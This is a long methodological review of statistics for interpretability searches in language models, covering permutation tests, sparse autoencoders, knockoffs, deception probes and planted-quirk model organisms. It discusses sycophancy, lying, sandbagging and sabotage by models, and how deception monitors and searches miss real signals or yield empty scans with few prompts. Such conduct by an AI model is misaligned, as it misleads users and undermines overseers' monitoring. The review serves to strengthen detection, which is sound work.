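For LLaMA-2, an ordinary t-test that treated the heads as independent gave p = 0.000007. The difference is about as large as in OLMo, but shuffling within layers produces a difference at least that large 43% of the time, so it mostly reflects which layers the retrieval heads are in. The Qwen and OLMo results remained significant after correction across the four models, but they have opposite signs, which is evidence against any general rule about retrieval heads and query weights.

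The p-value of 0.9998 for LLaMA-3.1 is suspicious because it means that almost every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real one. If the shuffled differences were centred on zero, a sample of 47 heads would give a difference smaller than 0.07 about a third of the time. The shuffled differences must therefore be centred well away from zero, which can easily happen because each shuffle keeps the retrieval heads in their original layers. The real difference would then be unusually low for heads in those layers. Bayram treats LLaMA-3.1 as showing no effect, but its layer-adjusted correlation was −0.15, not much weaker than Qwen's −0.21. A two-sided test should measure how far the real difference lies from the average of the shuffles, and it would probably have found smaller query weights in LLaMA-3.1's retrieval heads.

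Shuffling within layers also assumes that the heads in a layer are interchangeable. In Qwen, groups of seven heads share key and value weights. Bayram checked that retrieval heads didn't usually fill whole groups. Groups with at least one retrieval head had 2.1 on average, and only 3.7% of them consisted entirely of retrieval heads. But placing 59 heads at random among Qwen's 112 groups would give an average of about 1.3, so retrieval heads may cluster in groups more than their concentration in certain layers explains. Shuffling whole groups would be a stricter test.

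### Do sycophancy and lying use the same heads?

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether the attention heads involved in sycophancy are also involved in judging plain statements true or false, which the paper calls factual lying. Pandey tested sycophancy with prompts that gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question as the user's belief and asked if it was correct, and tested lying with prompts that asked whether a statement was true or false. The two tasks used different questions, with 200 pairs of prompts each.

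Pandey ranked the heads on each task by how much their contribution to the residual stream differed between right and wrong answers. The paper then counted how many heads were near the top of both lists. Gemma-2-2B-IT has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 were the same. If the two lists were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{15 \times 15}{208} = 1.08$$

so 13 is 12 times chance. The largest Llama models shared 51 and 57 of their top 72 heads, or 50 and 56 times chance. That does not mean the overlap is stronger than in Gemma, because complete overlap would be 14 times chance in Gemma and 71 times in these models. As a share of the list, Gemma's overlap is the highest (87%, against 71% and 79%).

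Both tasks could rely on the same few layers, which would produce some overlap by itself. Pandey therefore shuffled heads within layers in eight models, and the overlap was significant in all of them (p < 0.0001). With this null, the expected overlap is

$$\sum_l \frac{a_l\, b_l}{H_l}$$

where layer $l$ has $H_l$ heads, of which $a_l$ are on the first list and $b_l$ on the second.

The "12 times" figure doesn't use this stricter null, and the true ratio could be much lower. Gemma has 26 layers of eight heads. Suppose each task's top heads were all in the same four layers, with four heads in each of the first three layers and three in the fourth. The expected overlap would be 7.1 heads, so an overlap of 13 would be only 1.8 times chance. It would still occur in only about one shuffle in 11,000, so a p-value below 0.0001 is compatible with a modest ratio. A study that uses the stricter null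 should also report the average overlap in the shuffles.

The null rules out the explanation that the two tasks merely use the same layers, but some heads might still respond strongly to almost any difference between prompts. Pandey checked this with unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic, and found an overlap of 4 to 7 times chance. In Gemma that would be roughly four to eight of the 15 heads, which is a fairer baseline than the one head expected by chance. The observed overlap of 13 heads is well above it. But when Pandey told Gemma to lie, only six of the top 15 heads matched those for sycophancy, no more than for an unrelated task. The match was much better in some other models, such as Qwen3-8B, where 25 of 34 heads matched.

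Overlap also doesn't show that both tasks need the shared heads. Switching off the 13 heads in Gemma raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on true-or-false questions only changed from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference to the user, not knowledge. They respond to false statements in both tasks, but only one of the tasks seems to depend on them. The amount of overlap also depends on the ranking method. When Pandey ranked heads by patching them one at a time, ten of the top 15 matched in Gemma but only three of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B.

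Shuffling heads does not account for the choice of prompts. Each task used a single template, so the overlap might not hold for other wordings.

### Tens of thousands of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers use it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while a feature may respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal terms. For an activation $x$, it computes

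$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the function $f$ sets most of these numbers to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$ while keeping the number of active features small.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. In one typical setting, about 160 features were active at a time. Features, like heads, are in an arbitrary order, so there are no neighbours to join.

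If a researcher tests all 73,728 features for a link with deception and none of them has one, about 3,700 will still pass at p < 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is about |z| = 4.97, compared with 3.95 for 640 cells, so testing 115 times as many hypotheses raises the threshold by only about a quarter. The maximum-statistic method still needs only 999 shuffles, whereas Bonferroni's method with p-values from shuffles would need about 1.5 million.

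The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is an obvious choice for a first search, but it tests each feature separately. If one feature responds to "awful" and another to harsh adjectives in general, both will be associated with negative reviews, even if the first adds no information to the second. Knockoffs, a newer method, also control the false discovery rate. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) explains that they test conditional hypotheses, in this case whether a feature carries information about the label that the other features don't.

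### How knockoffs work

The method creates a synthetic copy of every feature that cannot have any connection of its own with the label, then compares the originals with the copies.

1. Estimate how the features vary together. In the usual version, this is their covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. Generate the copies without looking at the labels. With $x$ for the centred features of one text, the copies are $\tilde{x} = x(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + u$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix that sets how far each copy differs from its original, and $u$ is random Gaussian noise with covariance $2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$. The copies then have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each copy has the same correlation with the other originals as its own original has.
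3. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the originals and copies together, such as a logistic regression that pushes most coefficients towards zero.
4. Give each feature the score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$, the size of its own coefficient minus that of its copy. The original wins if the score is positive.
5. Find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

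and report every feature with a score of at least $t$.

If a feature adds nothing to the others, it is indistinguishable from its copy, so either is equally likely to win. The number of copies that win by at least $t$ therefore estimates the number of useless originals that do. The numerator of the fraction is never less than 1, so at a target of $q = 0.1$ the method has to report at least ten features or none. It is therefore poorly suited to finding one or two deception features.

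### 129 features for sentiment

In November 2025, Enkhbayar's *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied knockoffs to an autoencoder for the first time. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Estimating the features' covariance would have required more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active. That choice did not involve the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it leaves out 98% of the features, including rare ones, and a deception feature could well be rare.

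At a 10% target, the method selected 129 of the 512 features, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 copies won by that margin or more, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3%.

How much this means depends on the copies, because the guarantee assumes that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features. Swapping features with their copies must leave the data statistically the same. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution and acknowledges this in the abstract, but writes in the introduction that the method makes no assumption of normality. Autoencoder features are far from Gaussian. One of the highest-scoring features was active in only 5% of cases and zero in the rest, whereas a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. Such a feature is easy to tell from its copy, and a regression may treat them differently even when neither is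 useful.

*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) measures this kind of error by the divergence between a feature's true and assumed distributions given the other features. It shows that if the divergence is $\epsilon$ for even one feature, the false discovery rate can reach about $q(2 - e^{-\epsilon})$ in the worst case, which approaches twice the target rate $q$ as the divergence grows. A Gaussian gives exact zeros no probability, so for a feature that is usually zero the divergence is infinite and the theory gives no useful upper bound.

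Actual error rates may be much lower than this worst case. *ARK* (Fan, Gao and Lv, 2023) says there is overwhelming empirical evidence that knockoffs tolerate a wrong or estimated distribution. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) calls the method remarkably robust, based on tests in which the features had heavier tails than the model that generated the copies. But both the features and the model in those tests had continuous distributions, and a feature that is zero 95% of the time is a more severe mismatch.

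A researcher can check this directly by keeping the real activations, choosing 50 features, generating artificial labels that depend only on those 50, and running the whole procedure. Since they know which features matter, they can count the false discoveries, and repeating this with many sets of 50 gives the actual false discovery rate. They should also draw new copies several times for the real labels, because Enkhbayar used one random seed and another set of copies would produce a somewhat different list.

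Some of the paper's other conclusions go further than its method supports. Enkhbayar infers that the 75% of features that were not selected are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak or because other features carry the same information. The paper also reports that selected features scored 5.4 times as high as rejected ones, but this comparison is circular because the scores determined the selection. Finally, it describes features with strongly negative scores as misleading. In knockoff theory, a useless feature is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one, so these are probably useless features that scored negative by chance.

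### Interpretable features in a random transformer

Even if the copies were perfect and all 129 features really predicted sentiment, this would not show that the model had learned anything about sentiment.

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, even when a word repeated.

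They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model explained each feature from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts would activate the feature. In the largest model, these judgements scored about as high for the random networks as for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

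The likely reason is that each word still has its own vector, which also explains the random BERT's success with film reviews. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds only to "awful", and such a feature is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features become more abstract. They leave open whether autoencoders learn something extra from trained models, but argue that high average scores for explanations can't show that they do.

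In reply, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, compares autoencoders trained on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training. Those from the trained model did clearly better on most tests that use labelled data, especially sparse probing, which predicts a label such as a person's profession from a few features. They scored only slightly higher on automatic explanations.

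Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later found that some of these tests are more reliable than others. One of them, which measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, sometimes gave worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained. The most reliable was an expanded version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The sparse probing result is therefore the strongest part of the reply, and it is good evidence that autoencoders capture something the model learned in training.

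Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed its feature directions at random, or let them move only slightly from a random start, and trained the rest on a normal Gemma-2-2B. Explanation scores were 0.88 with the slightly adjustable directions, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. With completely fixed directions, the best single feature predicted a label with 70% accuracy in one setting, the same as with full training. However, fixed directions reconstructed the activations less accurately, and editing facts through them scored 0.57 to 0.62 instead of 0.72 to 0.74. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that three scores for image models clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones, while another rated the untrained one higher.

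### Why error control cannot certify a feature

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't remove these matches. A random direction that happens to align with sentiment will still predict sentiment on new prompts, because the alignment is fixed. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and knockoffs therefore correctly retain it.

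Enkhbayar's analysis would probably select features for words like "awful" and "dull" even in a Pythia-70M with random weights, and these would be true discoveries. In the *SAEBench* comparison, probes on the activations of the untrained Pythia-1B were right 84% of the time, compared with 94% after training, so such a search has plenty to find even in an untrained model.

To claim that a feature reflects something the model learned, the researcher needs a second null, made from untrained networks with random weights. Features in a random network have no counterparts in the trained one, so they can't be compared one by one. Instead, the researcher can train an autoencoder on each of 19 random networks, record the strongest association between any feature and the label in each, and keep only the trained model's features whose association is stronger than all 19. Korznikov and colleagues needed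 about 12 hours on one GPU to train an autoencoder on 500 million tokens, so training 19 would take nine or ten days. With the 100 million tokens that Heap and colleagues used, training all 19 would take about two days.

It takes less work to first check whether the feature predicts the label better than a list of the words that activate it most. If it doesn't, the feature is a word detector, which an autoencoder could also have found in an untrained network.

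## Missed signals, trivial effects and the choice of error rate in safety searches

Every correction for multiple comparisons makes real signals harder to find. In a search for deception, false findings and missed ones can both do harm. Suppose a company builds a monitor on a feature that has no connection with deception, and the monitor flags the 1% of responses where the feature is strongest. It will catch about 1% of deceptive responses, the same as flagging at random, and people will spend their time reading the wrong responses. If the company instead misses a real deception feature, it may announce that it searched the model and found nothing, and others may take this as evidence that the model is safe.

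A false lead in an early search wastes one follow-up experiment, but researchers may never return to a signal they missed. A false finding does much more harm once other people rely on it. It therefore makes sense to use a lenient threshold when searching for candidates, and to apply strict error control on fresh data before publishing a claim.

### What strictness costs in prompts

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Let $d$ be the standardised effect, the average effect divided by its standard deviation across prompt pairs. For 80% power at a threshold of $z^*$, the number of independent pairs must be about

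$$n = \left(\frac{z^* + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

because a normally distributed score has an 80% chance of landing above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The table applies this to an effect of 0.3 at one cell, using the thresholds worked out earlier for the 640-cell scan.

| Procedure | z-score needed | Pairs for 80% power | Power with 87 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 1.96 | 87 | 80% |
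| Benjamini-Hochberg, with 40 strong effects elsewhere | 2.94 | 159 | 44% |
| Maximum statistic | 3.48 | 208 | 25% |
| Bonferroni | 3.95 | 255 | 12% |

Searching 640 cells instead of testing one roughly triples the number of prompts needed. The number rises slowly after that, and a search through 73,728 autoencoder features would need about 375 pairs. Effect size matters much more, since halving it quadruples every number in the third column.

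These are independent pairs. The ten templates in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.3, can provide the equivalent of at most 10/0.3 ≈ 33 independent pairs, so no number of prompts would be enough. With 20 pairs per template, the Bonferroni threshold would require 86 templates.

Power for one cell also differs from power for the whole map. *PRISME*, a toolbox for measuring power in brain imaging, distinguishes the chance of detecting an effect at a given voxel from the chance of detecting any effect at all. Suppose 40 of the 640 cells have an effect of 0.3 and the researcher has 87 pairs. With Bonferroni's method, about five of the 40 will pass on average, and if the cells are independent, the chance that at least one passes is above 99%. The researcher could easily describe a signal that covers 40 cells as one confined to five.

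### How much brain imaging misses

The 2016 study of cluster thresholds counted only false positives. Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2019) measured how many real effects a cluster permutation test finds in *Cluster failure or power failure*. They drew samples from brain scans of people doing five tasks and compared each result with the full data from 480 to 493 people. The test detected less than 20% of medium-sized effects ($d$ = 0.5) on average, about a third of what uncorrected tests detected. Its sensitivity varied across the brain, even for effects of equal size. TFCE roughly doubled the detection rate, but its sensitivity varied more across the brain.

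Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022), in *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, repeated the exercise with connections between brain regions, using data from 1,000 people. With samples of 40 people and a 5% limit on the family-wise error rate, tests of single connections detected 3% of medium-sized effects, cluster tests 53% and TFCE 62%. Tests of single connections detected 80% when they controlled the false discovery rate instead. For tests of whole networks, switching to the false discovery rate raised power about as much as doubling the number of people.

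That advantage depends on how widespread the effects are. In the full data, 87% of connections differed between task and rest, so the Benjamini-Hochberg-type procedure could use a very lenient threshold. In a model scan where only one cell has an effect, the procedure's threshold is no more lenient than Bonferroni's. The cluster results should apply better to effects that persist through many layers than to those at a single layer.

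*The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* simulates strong brain effects in a few places and weak effects spread across the brain. Average power was 85% for the strong effects with 20 people, but below 9% for the weak effects even with 150 people. The analyses of weak effects usually still found something significant, so a few significant locations can come from either kind of effect.

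The largest estimate so far comes from Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026), who analysed 63 studies with 52,979 participants in *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging*. They corrected for sampling error, which spreads out estimated effects and makes many of them look too large. After this correction, between 79% and more than 99% of effects were smaller than 0.2, depending on the type of study. Detecting half of the effects in studies of task activity would take about 1,500 people with false discovery rate control and 5,000 with Bonferroni's method.

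In task studies, a test that combined measurements from the whole brain needed 25 people or fewer. With a language model, one can similarly train a single probe on activations from many layers together and test it once on new prompts. This avoids the correction for 640 cells if the claim is only that the model represents deception somewhere. However, it doesn't show where, and the larger probe may need more training data.

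Few laboratories can scan 5,000 people, but running a model on thousands of prompts is easy. Low power is therefore mostly avoidable in a model scan when the prompt is the unit of replication, but much harder to avoid when the unit is a trained model. With 20 models, even a single planned test has 80% power only if the effect is at least about two thirds of a standard deviation.

### A lenient search followed by a strict test

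Suppose one of the 640 cells has a patching effect of 0.3 and the rest have none. The researcher first patches every cell for 100 pairs and keeps those with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. The real cell passes 85% of the time, and about 32 cells with no effect also pass. The researcher then patches these 33 cells for 1,000 new pairs, from new templates, and applies Bonferroni's method to 33 tests instead of 640. The threshold is |z| = 3.17, and the real cell's expected z-score is 9.5, so it almost always passes. The chance that any cell with no effect passes this second test is at most 5%.

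| Design | Patched runs | Chance of confirming the real cell |
|---|---|---|
| One scan, 200 pairs, Bonferroni | 128,000 | 62% |
| One scan, 200 pairs, maximum statistic | 128,000 | 78% |
| 100 pairs for all cells, then 1,000 new pairs for about 33 | 97,000 | 85% |
| 100 pairs for all cells, then 100 new pairs for about 33 | 67,300 | 37% |

The two-stage search works well here because the second stage concentrates its runs on a few cells and new prompts are easy to obtain. When only 200 pairs are available, splitting them in half is worse than analysing them together, as the last row shows. Brain imaging researchers often face this kind of limit on data.

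Because the second stage uses only new prompts, the researcher can choose the candidates in any way, even by looking informally at the map, as long as the second stage tests every candidate on the final list. However, the search can only find cells chosen in the first stage, which misses the real cell 15% of the time in this example. A more lenient cut-off of 0.20 would lower that to 4% but produce about 128 false candidates.

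### How deception-probe studies choose a layer

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) ran preliminary experiments with deception probes on layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, then used layer 20. It tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses that were separate from the training data. To select the probe that worked best on average, it held out 50 responses from each of three of these datasets. With 150 responses, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so this selection could easily miss the best of several probes with similar accuracy. The other seven datasets played no part in the selection, so they are a cleaner test of how well the chosen probe transfers.

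They also report an "oracle", the best of all their probes on each dataset. They chose each of these probes using the same data they scored it on, so the scores are an upper limit and not an estimate of how a monitor would perform.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had given the best transfer between kinds of truth in the earlier study by Ying and colleagues. It trains its probes on role-playing responses and tests them on two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Taking the layer from earlier work prevents chance patterns in the new test sets from influencing the choice, provided the earlier study didn't use the same responses. But the best layer for one kind of falsehood may be a poor one for another, which would make the new probe look weaker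 than it could be.

The third approach avoids choosing a layer. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, trained a separate linear probe at each of six layers, at fixed depths between 30% and 90% of the way up every model. It used the six probes' average validation loss to decide when to stop training. This suits a detector, because nobody needs to know which layer supplies the signal, but a claim about the signal's location would still need a scan.

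### When every layer is significant

Prompts are easy to generate, and using many of them can also make trivial effects statistically significant. A probe with an accuracy of 52% is almost useless, but on 10,000 independent test prompts its z-score is 4, enough to pass Bonferroni's threshold for 640 cells. Few cells in a trained model have an effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts nearly every cell becomes significant.

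In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B to list animals, which it did in groups, such as farm animals followed by sea animals. At every second layer from 2 to 40, they used a method called the Jacobian lens to estimate how strongly the activations pointed to the next animal just before the model named it. The signal was weaker at all 20 layers when the next animal began a new group. They treated each of 100 lists as one observation, and the difference remained significant at every layer tested after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, with p-values from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁶⁹.

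These effects are not trivial, since the test statistics imply that the average difference was between 0.85 and 4.8 times its standard deviation across lists. But the p-values no longer help to compare layers. The difference was larger at layer 26 than at layer 10 (0.463 against 0.415 on the study's activation scale), yet the p-value at layer 26 was about 10¹⁷ times as large because the difference there varied more from list to list. All 100 lists were responses to the same prompt, so even a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹ is no evidence about other prompts.

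Brain imaging researchers have argued for years about how to handle trivial effects. Friston, one of SPM's developers, proposed in 2012 that researchers should avoid very large samples because they detect trivial effects, whereas small samples mostly detect only large ones. In *Sixteen is not magic*, Yarkoni agrees that trivial effects are not worth studying but objects to avoiding large samples. Small samples exaggerate the effects they detect and miss many important ones. A better solution is to collect many prompts and test whether an effect is large enough to matter, not just whether it exists.

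### The smallest effect that matters

The researcher must decide in advance how large an effect has to be to matter, which depends on how the result will be used. For example, a deception monitor might be allowed to flag 1% of honest responses. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses are normally distributed with the same spread, the gap between their averages determines how many deceptive responses the monitor catches.

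| Gap, in standard deviations of the scores | AUC | Deceptive responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |

A gap of 0.3 could be interesting in a study of how models represent honesty, but a monitor would probably need a gap of at least 2.

With $\delta$ for the smallest effect that matters and $\hat{\theta}$ for the estimated effect, the test statistic becomes

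$$z = \frac{\hat{\theta} - \delta}{\text{SE}(\hat{\theta})}$$

and only large positive values count. If $\delta$ is an accuracy of 60%, the probe with 52% on 10,000 prompts fails, while one with 63% passes easily (z = 6.1). In a patching scan, the researcher can subtract $\delta$ from every pair's effect and then use sign flips and the maximum statistic as before, provided the effects are roughly symmetric around their average. Shuffling labels doesn't work for this test, because it produces the accuracies expected with no signal instead of a signal of size $\delta$. For probes, the researcher can bootstrap over templates.

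Another approach is to put a confidence interval around the effect at every cell, wide enough that there is a 95% chance that all 640 intervals contain the true values. Each interval is

$$\hat{\theta}_c \pm q\,\text{SE}(\hat{\theta}_c)$$

where $q$ comes from the maximum statistic. To get it for a patching scan, the researcher subtracts each cell's own average from its effects and then flips signs as before. With the earlier value of 3.48 and 200 pairs, each interval extends about 0.25 standard deviations either way.

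Each cell's interval then lies entirely above $\delta$, lies entirely below it, or includes it, in which case the data are inconclusive. An ordinary significance map leaves the second and third kinds of cell blank, without distinguishing them. *Semiparametric confidence sets for cross-sectional and longitudinal neuroimaging* uses such intervals to compare the hippocampus in people with early psychosis and healthy people. No voxel had a lower limit above zero, so the study could not confirm a difference anywhere. But in some regions the upper limit was below 0.4, which made a large effect unlikely there.

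### What a claim of absence needs

A scan with no significant cells is weak evidence that a model lacks a signal. With 87 pairs and Bonferroni's threshold, a test misses an effect of 0.3 at a given cell 88% of the time. Strict correction makes an empty scan more likely whether or not the signal exists, so a company that wanted to report no deception features could get that result by using few prompts and correcting for many tests.

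An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as some margin $\Delta$, in either direction, and the data must rule this out. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests at 5%. For an estimated standardised effect $\hat{d}$, both must succeed:

$$\hat{d} + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{d} - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -\Delta$$

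This is the same as requiring a 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

The claim that no cell in the map has an effect as large as $\Delta$ requires every cell to pass its test, so the tests need no further correction for multiple comparisons. But when the claim is true, getting all 640 cells to pass takes more data than getting one to pass. With a margin of 0.3 and true effects of exactly zero, 80% power takes about 95 pairs for one cell and 303 for 640 independent cells. With a margin of 0.1, it takes about 860 and 2,730. The scan needs more pairs if some cells have small nonzero effects within the margin.

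A researcher who looks at the map first and then claims absence only in the layers that passed needs the wider intervals that cover all cells at once.

In a patching scan, passing the test only bounds the average effect on the kind of prompt tested, and positive and negative effects on different prompts can cancel out. In a probe scan, it only bounds what a particular kind of probe could learn from the available training data, and a larger or nonlinear probe might still detect the signal. Neither result shows that the model will not deceive people, so a claim of safety also needs evidence that the method detects deception when it is present.

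### Measuring the detection rate with planted behaviours

Researchers can train a model to have a known behaviour, run the whole search on it, and check whether the search finds the behaviour. Repeating this with many models gives a detection rate, and running the same search on unaltered models gives a false alarm rate.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much this rate depends on the way the behaviour was planted. They made 61 versions of two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, including training on example answers, documents, and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that all the models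 showed the quirk about equally often.

The detection rate still varied widely. One search method used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and a second language model that tried to name the quirk. It succeeded in 41.1% of attempts on the trained models. Success fell to 16.3% when a fresh model of a different design had learned the quirk from a trained model's outputs, and to 5.6% if that trained model had learned from preference pairs. The rate was 10.8% when the quirk was mixed into the model's normal preference training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises.

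Szablewski and colleagues also found large differences between layers. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model, converted the difference into probabilities for words, and added up the probabilities of words related to the quirk. For one submarine model, the total was 0.0004 at layer 7, 0.003 at layer 14 and 0.687 at layer 15, the last layer, so a search that stopped at layer 14 would have found almost nothing. At layer 15, the totals for the five submarine models in this comparison ranged from 0.034 to 0.687, although all five mentioned submarines about equally often. Adding the activation difference back into the model to exaggerate the quirk worked better at the middle layer for Italian food and at later layers for submarines.

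The main results use the best layer for each model, and the paper acknowledges that its confidence intervals for the activation oracle don't account for this selection. Lucky selection among two or three layers can't explain a gap between 41% and 16%. But someone who searches a model for an unknown behaviour can't know which layer will work, so the detection rate should be measured with a rule fixed in advance, such as reporting anything found at any of the layers after correction.

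A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a behaviour is absent when the search has a higher detection rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some unwanted behaviour, and that the search gives a false alarm in 5% of models without it.

| Detection rate | Chance that the behaviour is present after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 16% | 8.9% |
| 41% | 6.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

With a detection rate of 16%, finding nothing hardly changes the picture.

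Showing that a search has a high detection rate takes many models. If it finds the behaviour in all 20 models where it was planted, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 86%. That bound assumes the 20 models are a random sample of the ways the behaviour could arise, which they are not if they were all trained by one method. The quirks in this study were also simple and the models small, and most of the successful searches relied on comparing the altered model with the original, which is often impossible for a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training. A company that wants to rely on a search that found nothing should therefore plant the behaviour in several ways, include copies trained on another model's outputs, and report the detection rate for each method separately, because the average could be high even if the search finds almost nothing for one method.
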